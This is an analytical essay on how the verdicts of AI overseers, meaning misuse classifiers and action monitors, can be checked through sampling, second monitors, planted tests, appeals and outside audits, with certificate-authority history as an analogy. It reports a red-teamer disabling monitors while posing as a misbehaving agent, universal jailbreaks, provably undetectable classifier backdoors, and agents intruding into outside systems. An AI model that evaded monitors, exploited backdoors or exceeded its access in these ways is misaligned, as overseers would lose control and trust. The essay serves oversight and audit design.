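Wrongful approvals often harm someone other than the user. If an agent copies a customer's medical file to the wrong server, the customer doesn't see the command or the approval and may never learn of either. When a misuse classifier wrongly approves a request, the only outsider who sees the approval may be the person who wanted the forbidden answer.

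Wrongful blocks are easier to find than wrongful approvals, because the blocked user usually knows and has a reason to complain. Wrongful approvals have no equivalent of the domain owner, who has a reason to check public logs for wrongly issued certificates, so a company needs substitutes for that role.

### Random re-examination by people

The simplest substitute is to draw approvals at random and have people judge them again. If a share r of approvals is wrongful, the chance that n random reviews include at least one is

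1 − (1 − r)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful approval, reviewers need to check a random sample of about n = 3 ÷ r approvals, where r is the share that are wrongful. If one approval in 100,000 is wrongful, they need to check about 300,000. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person.

That calculation assumes reviewers recognise every wrongful approval they see. Anthropic's 2026 study of permission prompts suggests they might not. Its testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that the classifier had let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have stopped about 16 of those. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, and those are the ones a reviewer of approvals has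 to catch.

| Share of wrongful approvals that reviewers recognise | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 |
| 5.2%, as in Anthropic's study | 5.8 million |

The last row is too pessimistic for trained reviewers, who would have more at stake than the testers did. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 1% of sound approvals, 300,000 reviews would produce about 3,000 false alarms and find three wrongful approvals, and someone would have to tell them apart.

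Even then, the reviews would find only a tiny share of the errors. With a billion approvals a day, an error rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 wrongful approvals. Random review can therefore estimate how often an overseer errs, but it will rarely help a particular victim.

Reviewers can find a wrongful approval with far fewer reviews if they concentrate on risky actions. Suppose that one approval in 100,000 is wrongful, that one in 1,000 concerns something irreversible, such as a deletion or a payment, and that half of all wrongful approvals are in this irreversible group. Then one in 200 of the group is wrongful, and a random sample of about 600 from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. These numbers are invented, but wrongful approvals seem likely to be somewhat concentrated among risky actions. The company should still review a few ordinary approvals, in case it has misjudged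 which actions are risky.

An append-only log makes the sample harder to rig. The company first publishes a tree head that fixes the list of verdicts. An outsider then draws entry numbers at random, and the company has to produce the matching records for someone who may lawfully read them. The random numbers must come from a source the company can't influence. If they came from the root hash, the company could keep changing the salt in one entry until the sample contained only harmless cases.

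### A second AI monitor

A second AI monitor can read far more approvals than people can. Suppose it flags 80% of wrongful approvals and 0.1% of sound ones. If 10,000 of a billion approvals were wrongful, it would flag 8,000 correctly and about a million by mistake. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be right, so it would be unwise to treat a flag as proof that an approval was wrongful.

The same monitor would be very useful, though, as a filter for human reviewers. About one flagged approval in 126 would be wrongful, so a random sample of 376 flags would have a 95% chance of including one. A random sample from the whole log would need 300,000 approvals for the same chance. But reading every flag, at two minutes each, would require 4,200 people working eight-hour days to keep up.

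The 80% must be the second monitor's score on cases the first one approved. Its score on dangerous commands in general would probably be higher, as the testers' was. Models trained on similar data may also share blind spots, so agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence than it seems.

Giving the second monitor different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see tool outputs, but a monitor that reviews the session an hour later could read them. A misleading passage in them might still fool this monitor, but couldn't make it let a harmful action through. The monitor could also spend longer on each case, since no agent would be waiting.

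People would still have to review some approvals that the second monitor didn't flag. In the example, the monitor misses 2,000 wrongful approvals a day, and nobody would discover that by reviewing only the approvals it flagged.

### Planted test cases

Li and colleagues also tested the log-monitoring services with 102 certificates obtained for their own domains, so this time they knew every certificate the services should find. Four services found all of them within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 after about four weeks.

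An overseer's owner can plant requests that the overseer should block. Planting is efficient because the tester doesn't have to wait for bad requests to turn up. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the overseer approves 1% of the bad ones, about one approval in 100,000 is wrongful. Random review would need about 300,000 cases to find one. But if the overseer approved 1% of planted cases, the chance that it would block 300 of them in a row is

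0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If it blocks all 300, the owner can be about 95% confident that its miss rate on such cases is below 1%. If it misses one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to cases like those planted. Testing an overseer on three hundred versions of a command to delete a database shows very little about how it handles payments. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the planted commands were plainly dangerous, but most of the real misses it examined in auto mode were misreadings of consent. An overseer could get an excellent result on a test of obvious dangers and still misread consent.

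The tester must also prevent harm when the overseer approves a planted request. The tool server could keep a secret list of planted commands and discard them after the verdict instead of running them, so the overseer handles them exactly like real ones.

The tester might want to leave out the failures. To rule this out, the tester can log a salted hash of the full list of cases before the tests and reveal the list afterwards. Reviewers can then use the verdicts' sequence numbers to check whether every case on the list has a result.

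### Harm that comes to light later

People discover some wrongful approvals through the damage they cause. A company whose database has vanished will look for the cause, and can use the receipt kept by the tool server to find the verdict, the policy in force and the evidence the overseer had. Such cases are the best evidence of error available because they involve real requests and real consequences. The 52 cases in Anthropic's test of auto mode were of this kind, and could also be used to test later versions.

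Reported harms are a biased sample of wrongful approvals, because people are likely to notice a deleted database but may never notice a copied password file. The number of reported harms is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful approvals.

Harm can also surface after the records are gone. The EU AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but TurkTrust's mistake went unnoticed for 16 months and the first Fina certificate for 18. If an overseer's owner destroyed its records after six months, the hashes would remain in the log, but nobody could reconstruct what had happened from them.

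One discovered case can lead to others, as when Google searched the certificate logs for more victims of the hijackers. If an overseer's log contains only salted hashes, the public can't search it for similar approvals. The company or someone else with access to the full records has to search them, as Anthropic did with the old conversations from its contractor system.

### Appeals against blocks

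A person who appeals against a block gives the reviewer much of the information that a reviewer of approvals lacks, including the purpose of the request and a reason to think the verdict was wrong. But people can only appeal against blocks they know about. Users could not appeal against the safeguard that Fable 5 had at launch, because it was hidden.

Blocks are usually much rarer than approvals, so reviewing them is manageable. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, few enough for one person to read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a refusal rate of 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a billion requests a day would produce 500,000 refusals. If 1% of those led to appeals and each took five minutes, about 52 people working eight-hour days could handle them. The 1% appeal rate is a guess, and it would probably rise if appealing were easy and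 often successful.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of blocks that are wrongful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrongful, and that 40 of the people wrongly blocked appeal, along with 10 of the 900 rightly blocked. If every appeal is decided correctly, 80% succeed, although only 10% of the blocks were wrongful. To estimate the true rate, the company would also have to review a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed. A sample of 300 would be enough for a rough estimate when the rate is near 10%.

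An appeal should go to a person, or at least to a different reviewer. When a Codex user approves a retry of a denied action, the request returns to the same reviewer that denied it. The reviewer can now take the user's approval into account, which may settle a question of consent, but it may repeat any other mistake. Whoever hears the appeal needs the policy that was in force when the decision was made, which they can identify from the log of configurations.

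Appeals also give attackers information. Someone who submits 50 versions of a forbidden request and appeals against each block could learn where the classifier's threshold lies. Limiting appeals per account would slow this down, but honest users whom a badly tuned classifier blocks repeatedly could run out of appeals.

Finally, an appeal can correct a misapplied policy but not a policy that is too broad. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries, so an appeal over a blocked question about a blood test should have failed under those rules. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the rules, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Thousands of failed appeals about blood tests would have been good evidence for that change, even if all of them had been decided correctly.

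## What outside audits of an overseer can establish

Random reviews, planted tests and appeals all depend on the company that runs the overseer to carry them out honestly and report the results. An outside audit gives that work to an independent body. CAs have had to pass yearly audits for about two decades, so their record gives a fair idea of what an audit can establish.

### The annual audit of a certificate authority

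Root programmes accept audits under two schemes. In WebTrust, the accountants' association CPA Canada licenses accounting firms to examine CAs. In the European scheme, the standards body ETSI writes the requirements, and national accreditation bodies approve the firms that check whether CAs meet them. Under both schemes, the CA chooses and pays its auditor.

The auditor reads the CA's published practices, interviews staff, visits the premises and examines a sample of records, for instance to see whether staff checked that applicants controlled their domains. The CA must also check a random sample of at least 3% of its own certificates each quarter, but a sample that small can easily miss rare errors. A 3% sample would have about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of including at least one of the twelve certificates Fina issued for 1.1.1.1, and the reviewer would still have had to notice the problem.

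In a WebTrust report, the CA's management states that the CA's controls were effective over a certain period, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that statement is fair "in all material respects". The report lists the CA certificates and sites it covers. The auditor's opinion offers a high but not absolute level of assurance, which accountants call reasonable assurance. Because the opinion covers the controls and not each certificate, a CA can sign a false certificate and still deserve a clean report.

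The audit opinion also describes the past. An audit period can last a year, and the industry's rules allow another three months to publish the report. A fault from the first day of the period could therefore be 15 months old before anyone outside reads about it.

### Why a clean report stopped being enough

DigiNotar held a current audit certificate when intruders broke in, and two audits missed eMudhra's keys. Root programmes had lost some confidence in auditors well before the eMudhra case. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Mozilla acted against WoSign and announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company.

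Root programmes still require audits, but they now treat a clean report as a minimum. They expect CAs to explain failures in public as they happen. Software checks that the fingerprint of each CA certificate appears in an audit report, so a CA can't leave out a problematic one. Mozilla also asks about the qualifications of the people who did the audit.

The public logs provide a further check, because anyone can compare a clean report with the certificates the CA issued during the same period. If those certificates are bad, the auditor has to explain why the report was clean. An auditor of AI overseers doesn't currently face that risk, because no company publishes its overseers' verdicts.

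### What an auditor learns at each level of access

An auditor who has only published documents can look for contradictions and check whether the company's claims are precise enough to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too high-level for anyone to confirm or refute. The same is true of many claims about overseers. For example, "Our classifier detects misuse" is too vague to test, unlike "Our classifier covers all traffic on these six products and misses under 5% of this test set."

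With more access, an auditor can conclude more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. Applied to an overseer, they look roughly like this:

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries, with safety classifiers on or off; the company's own statements | Standard tests of this system turned up no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
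| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews, some access to model internals | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Faults in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All weights and training data, and any system or decision, over several years | The company's claims are very likely true | Deception that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
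| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They consider AAL-1 achievable now, and in January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

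Even at AAL-1, being able to switch the classifiers off helps an auditor avoid crediting them with the main model's own refusals. Suppose a classifier reads only the model's answers, and an auditor sends 300 dangerous requests. None gets a harmful answer while the classifier is on, but when the auditor switches it off, the model still refuses 290 of them. The classifier therefore had only ten harmful answers to catch, and catching all ten shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 26%.

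An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public products would not have found the switch that disabled the biological-risk classifier on its contractor system, because the auditor would have been testing a different route to the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An AAL-2 auditor who asked for the classifier's logs on the contractor system would have found none, but might have sampled other systems instead and missed the switch. At AAL-3, every system is in scope and automated monitoring checks for configuration changes, so the switch should have been found within days.

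AAL-2 looks like the best value because most failures in this field so far have been errors rather than fraud. It can detect carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, and it includes a check that the audited model is the deployed one. But its conclusions go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change, for instance when an overseer's logged configuration changes.

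The AAL framework doesn't specify which claims about an overseer to test. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), part of a series on a method that Apollo Research is piloting with OpenAI, proposes six claims for evaluators who work inside a developer. Three of these are that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a model that had set itself up to run without authorisation, and that they deserve trust, which is uncertain because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so an auditor of a classifier that can block would need further claims, including one about wrongful blocks.

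### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if they did have it. An appendix describes the monitors and the classifiers that can block actions inside the company.

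For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they read about the monitors but did not test them for this review. They call the review relatively lightweight, and by the standards of Brundage and colleagues it does not reach even AAL-1.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

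The review is therefore weak support for the overseers, even though its main conclusion agrees with Anthropic's. It would have reached much the same conclusion if the monitors had been poor, as long as the models were too limited to exploit them. As models improve, their limits will provide less reassurance and the quality of the monitors will matter more.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report couldn't have known this. The reviewers couldn't tell the public everything they had read, but they could say whether the missing evidence made the monitoring look better or worse. That alone is a good reason to have an outsider read the full version.

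Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. Its comments led METR to make minor wording changes, clarify some points and improve the methodology somewhat, but METR changed none of its conclusions.

### What deeper access added

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced closer access for METR. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff members had begun to receive company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

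A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. It concerns the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

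The public version of Anthropic's report was less precise than the private version, but it is hard to call it false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was accurate would probably have passed it.

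An earlier case shows why auditors should publish their reasons as well as their verdict. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low. But it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only its verdict, readers could have taken it as an endorsement of a report that METR considered inadequate.

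Just preparing for an outside examination can also expose errors. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff preparing material for METR found a set of transcripts the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

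### Attacking the safeguards directly

An auditor can also try to defeat an overseer. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. This conclusion holds only while models plan in text that a monitor can read.

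For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a system's safeguards for a range of forbidden requests. They found one in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

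How long each system took to break is more informative than a pass or fail. An audit that stopped after five hours would have passed the second system, and one with no time limit would have failed both. A report on an overseer should therefore include how long skilled people tried to break it. It also matters that these experts wanted to succeed, since an auditor who hopes for another contract may not try as hard in the sixth hour as in the first.

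### A backdoor that no test can find

Some faults would escape an audit no matter how much effort went into it. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for backdoors, which are secret ways to control a classifier. Whoever holds the key to a backdoor can get the answer they want by slightly changing almost any input. An overseer with a backdoor would handle ordinary requests correctly but approve a dangerous one that carried the right hidden mark.

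The paper's first result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does. Let h be the honest classifier and h′ the backdoored one. For every test T that runs in a practical amount of time and can only send queries,

| Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h′] | ≤ a negligible amount

Here "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length. In practice, a tester without the key can do no better than guess whether there is a backdoor, and can't find an input on which the two classifiers disagree.

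Suppose the hidden mark works like a random 128-bit code. An auditor who sent a billion random queries a day for a century would have about a one in 10²⁵ chance of hitting it. A perfect score on 300 planted cases would also give no information about requests that someone built with the key.

The second result concerns inspection and covers only certain methods that learn from randomly generated features. With these methods, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer can even use the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The result relies on further assumptions that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

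Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as decisive against current ways of holding an outside trainer to account. That claim is fair for audits that only query the model. Their result about inspecting a model's weights doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, so inspecting an ordinary overseer's weights might reveal a backdoor. But no known method is guaranteed to find one. An auditor can honestly report having looked for backdoors and found none, but not that the overseer has none.

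The theorem assumes a trainer who wants a backdoor, so it doesn't show that backdoors are likely. It matters most when a company buys its overseer from a supplier, or when the audit is supposed to protect outsiders from the company. In those cases the auditor has to watch the training. For example, the auditor could supply the random numbers after the company had committed to its code and data, though someone would still have to confirm that the training run used those numbers.

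### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A later paper by Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), shows that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it or having access to the model's code or weights.

A simplified case shows the principle. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that for any inputs x and r

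f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get the answer for x without sending x to the model, a user picks r at random, asks for the answers for x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. The random shift scrambles any hidden mark in x, so the model can't react to it. Because the model may still make occasional ordinary errors, the user repeats this with new random values and combines the results.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a mathematical pattern. The paper proves its results for linear and polynomial functions and for another class with similarly strong structure. No known formula of that kind determines whether a shell command is dangerous, so the guarantee doesn't extend to present overseers. A looser version might still help, in which a separate program rewords each request before the overseer reads it. Rewording would remove many hidden marks, but it might also remove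 the detail that made a command dangerous, and nobody has proved that this version would work.

### Who audits the auditor

Auditors need checking too, and their most obvious conflict of interest is money. A CA that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different one the next year, and an AI company could do the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, draw income from several sources and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited or auditing companies they have worked for. For AAL-3, they say someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

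Personal ties are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it grants METR.

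Despite these ties, METR has criticized Anthropic in its published reviews, calling one of the company's reports far from adequate and the evidence in another insufficient. But the point about revocable authority is strong. Browsers would soon stop trusting a CA that dismissed its auditors. Anthropic would suffer some embarrassment if it dismissed METR, but its products would work as before.

An auditor who has seen secret evidence may also be unable to show the public why a conclusion is right. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, which would let outsiders tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, and cites METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts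 or code. Full disclosure about an overseer could also reveal its weak spots to attackers. In that case, a second auditor with the same access could check the first one's work.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also test auditors by planting faults. For example, it could arrange with a company to switch off one classifier on one minor system during an audit, with a safe substitute in place, and see whether the auditor noticed. This would test competence much better than reviewing the auditor's paperwork.

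### The audit duty in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law also sets rules on the auditor's competence, on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report.

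The developer hires the auditor, as in the CA schemes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the bill's independence criteria cover financial ties. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor could therefore see the kind of withheld examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, and the company couldn't lawfully keep them from everyone.

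The audit covers less than the auditor can access. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. If a developer promises in its framework that a classifier will screen every request about biological weapons, the auditor should check whether it does, on every system the promise covers. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", a weak classifier might pass. Overseers that guard against lesser harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, may fall outside the audit.

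The developer also writes the framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026), the developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer could therefore weaken a promise about its overseer and pass the next audit against the new text. CAs also write their own practice statements, but they must meet industry rules that no single CA controls. There is no comparable standard for AI overseers yet.

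## Withdrawing trust from an overseer

An auditor can report that an overseer is faulty, and a log can prove it, but neither can take the overseer out of service. On the web, browser makers have that power over CAs. A CA can sell certificates only because browsers accept them, so a CA that browsers reject loses most of its business. DigiNotar's business collapsed within weeks of browsers rejecting it. Other CAs therefore have a reason to care about what people find in the logs.

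### Four ways to stop trusting a certificate authority

| Method | What stops working | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one certificate | That certificate | The CA may have signed others that nobody has found | A false Google certificate, 2015 |
| Block an issuer | Everything one intermediate CA has signed | Programs that never fetch a blocklist still accept it | eMudhra, 2026 |
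| Remove a root | Everything under that root, old and new | Websites with sound certificates break too | DigiNotar, 2011 |
| Trust only what was in a log before a set date | New certificates | Software needs to support the date rule | Entrust, 2024 |

The last method depends on receipts. A CA writes the issue date on its own certificates and can backdate it, as WoSign did. Each receipt has a second date, which the log signs. In the Entrust case, Chrome rejects a certificate if its earliest receipt is dated after the cut-off. To get around this, a CA would need a log operator to backdate a receipt. If the operator then added the entry to the log, anyone who had saved the log's tree heads could show that it was added later than the receipt's date.

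Browser makers could also set the cut-off in the past. If intruders stole a CA's key on 3 May and the CA noticed on 20 May, a cut-off of 2 May would block everything the intruders signed and leave older certificates working.

An overseer's approval may last only a minute, so there are few old approvals to protect. The method would be useful, though, for standing permissions, such as letting an agent read a mailbox for a month. A tool server could honour the permissions that have receipts from before the fault and send the rest back for a new decision.

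### The certificate Google never ordered

Symantec, a security company, owned several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2015 its CAs accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates.

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's CA Thawte signed an extended validation (EV) precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. For EV certificates, the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity. Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January, and Somogyi and Eijdenberg wrote in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google found this one in the public logs. Symantec said it came from an internal test. The precertificate was valid for one day, and Chrome blocked its key. Google was partly lucky to find it, because Chrome did not yet require logging for ordinary certificates.

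After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google then found more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". On 12 October, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google demanded an outside security audit and an explanation of why Symantec had missed the certificates Google found. It also required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

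### 127 certificates or 30,000

In January 2017 someone reported more questionable Symantec certificates on Mozilla's public mailing list. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four partners able to check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's name, much like Comodo's resellers.

In March, Google wrote that an initial set of 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading. Its statement, reproduced in the blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, said that "127 certificates – not 30,000" had been misissued and that no consumer had been harmed.

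Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports that investigators confirmed 127 misissued certificates. But CrossCert, one of Symantec's partners, had kept incomplete records of its telephone checks, so nobody could establish whether it had done them properly. Symantec committed to revalidating more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates and reviewing more than 20,000 from its other partners, relying on those partners' own records. Some of those partners had poor audits. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its own audit to save money, and Symantec hadn't noticed.

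Google was right to count the uncertain cases against Symantec, even though Symantec correctly said that nobody had proved 30,000 misissuances. A certificate authority exists to provide assurance, and Symantec could provide none in those cases. A dispute about an AI overseer could easily take the same form. If a month of the overseer's records were missing, its owner could truthfully report that investigators had confirmed only a handful of wrongful approvals.

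### A removal that took nineteen months

Google judged that removing Symantec at once would be too disruptive. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data, though busy websites inflated that figure. Google instead proposed to shorten the maximum lifetime it would accept for existing Symantec certificates over a few versions of Chrome, from 33 months to nine. New certificates would last nine months at most, so that if Google had to act again, every website could switch certificates within that time.

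Website owners objected in the same discussion that they would suffer for Symantec's mistakes. One developer pointed out that even under a gradual plan, each individual site would break all at once, and suggested warnings that grew more severe with each browser version. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that a browser showing only a warning would still send the user's private data over the suspect connection.

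Symantec (2017) argued that withdrawing trust from its certificates was most dangerous where browser makers couldn't see the effects. Some customers had built devices and phone apps that accepted only certificates from a Symantec root, so replacing the certificates would mean rewriting the software on every device. Others expected to spend months or years finding out which of their systems depended on Symantec. As an alternative, Symantec offered more frequent audits and fresh domain checks. Its worries about old devices were reasonable, but it mostly offered more audits, which had already failed to expose its partners' problems.

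Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final timetable. In April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it would reject all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. The first group predated Google's logging requirement, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls it the most at risk. Google acknowledged that these dates were significantly later than it had first proposed. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which offered free replacement certificates. PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act* puts the sale price at $950 million.

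In October 2018, Mozilla postponed the last step in Firefox because well over 1% of the million most popular sites had still not switched (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). The Register (2018) thought this figure too high, since the researcher Scott Helme had counted 1,139 such sites, or about 0.1%. Google (2018) went ahead on 17 October, nineteen months after its first proposal and three years after it found the false certificate. It showed full-screen warnings to a small share of Chrome users at first, then extended them to everyone over several weeks.

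### Entrust in 2024

The removal of the CA Entrust was much faster. Google announced it in June 2024 with a cut-off at the end of October, which it later moved to 11 November, so the process took under five months. Mozilla followed on 31 July, when Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Firefox would also reject only certificates issued after a cut-off date. PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024* (2024) gives that date as 30 November.

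Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve by Entrust. Under Chrome's policy, a CA must offer users enough value to outweigh the risk of trusting it, and Google judged that Entrust no longer did. Mozilla had earlier described the latest incidents as relatively minor at first. Entrust made them serious by responding badly, including by deliberately continuing to issue certificates it knew were wrong. Neither Google nor Mozilla accused Entrust of a break-in or a stolen key.

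Existing Entrust certificates kept working until they expired, whereas Symantec's customers had to replace theirs. Companies could also override the decision, at their own risk, by installing Entrust's root on their own computers. Entrust arranged to supply customers with certificates through another CA, SSL.com, according to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*.

The protection was less complete outside browsers. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, warned that many Linux and open-source programs use Mozilla's list of roots. A program that can only trust or distrust a root as a whole must either accept Entrust's new certificates or reject its old ones as well.

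### GoDaddy's revocations over a documentation error

The rules can force a CA to withdraw its own certificates even when nobody is in danger. In October 2026 an outsider told the CA GoDaddy that some of its certificates didn't match its published policy document. GoDaddy explained in Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* that the policy identifiers and links in the certificates differed from those in the document. It stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and started again. Under industry rules, it still had to revoke every certificate it had issued in breach of the old text within five days, 404,607 of them by the first count.

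GoDaddy missed the deadline. In its report on the delay, also filed under Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, the company said it had revoked 170,566 certificates by then, about 42%. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) gives the final figures from GoDaddy's update of 22 October. Of 403,643 certificates, GoDaddy had revoked 378,067 and the other 25,576 had expired. *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that some of Gibraltar's government websites were affected. Visitors to those sites could see security warnings although nobody had attacked the sites.

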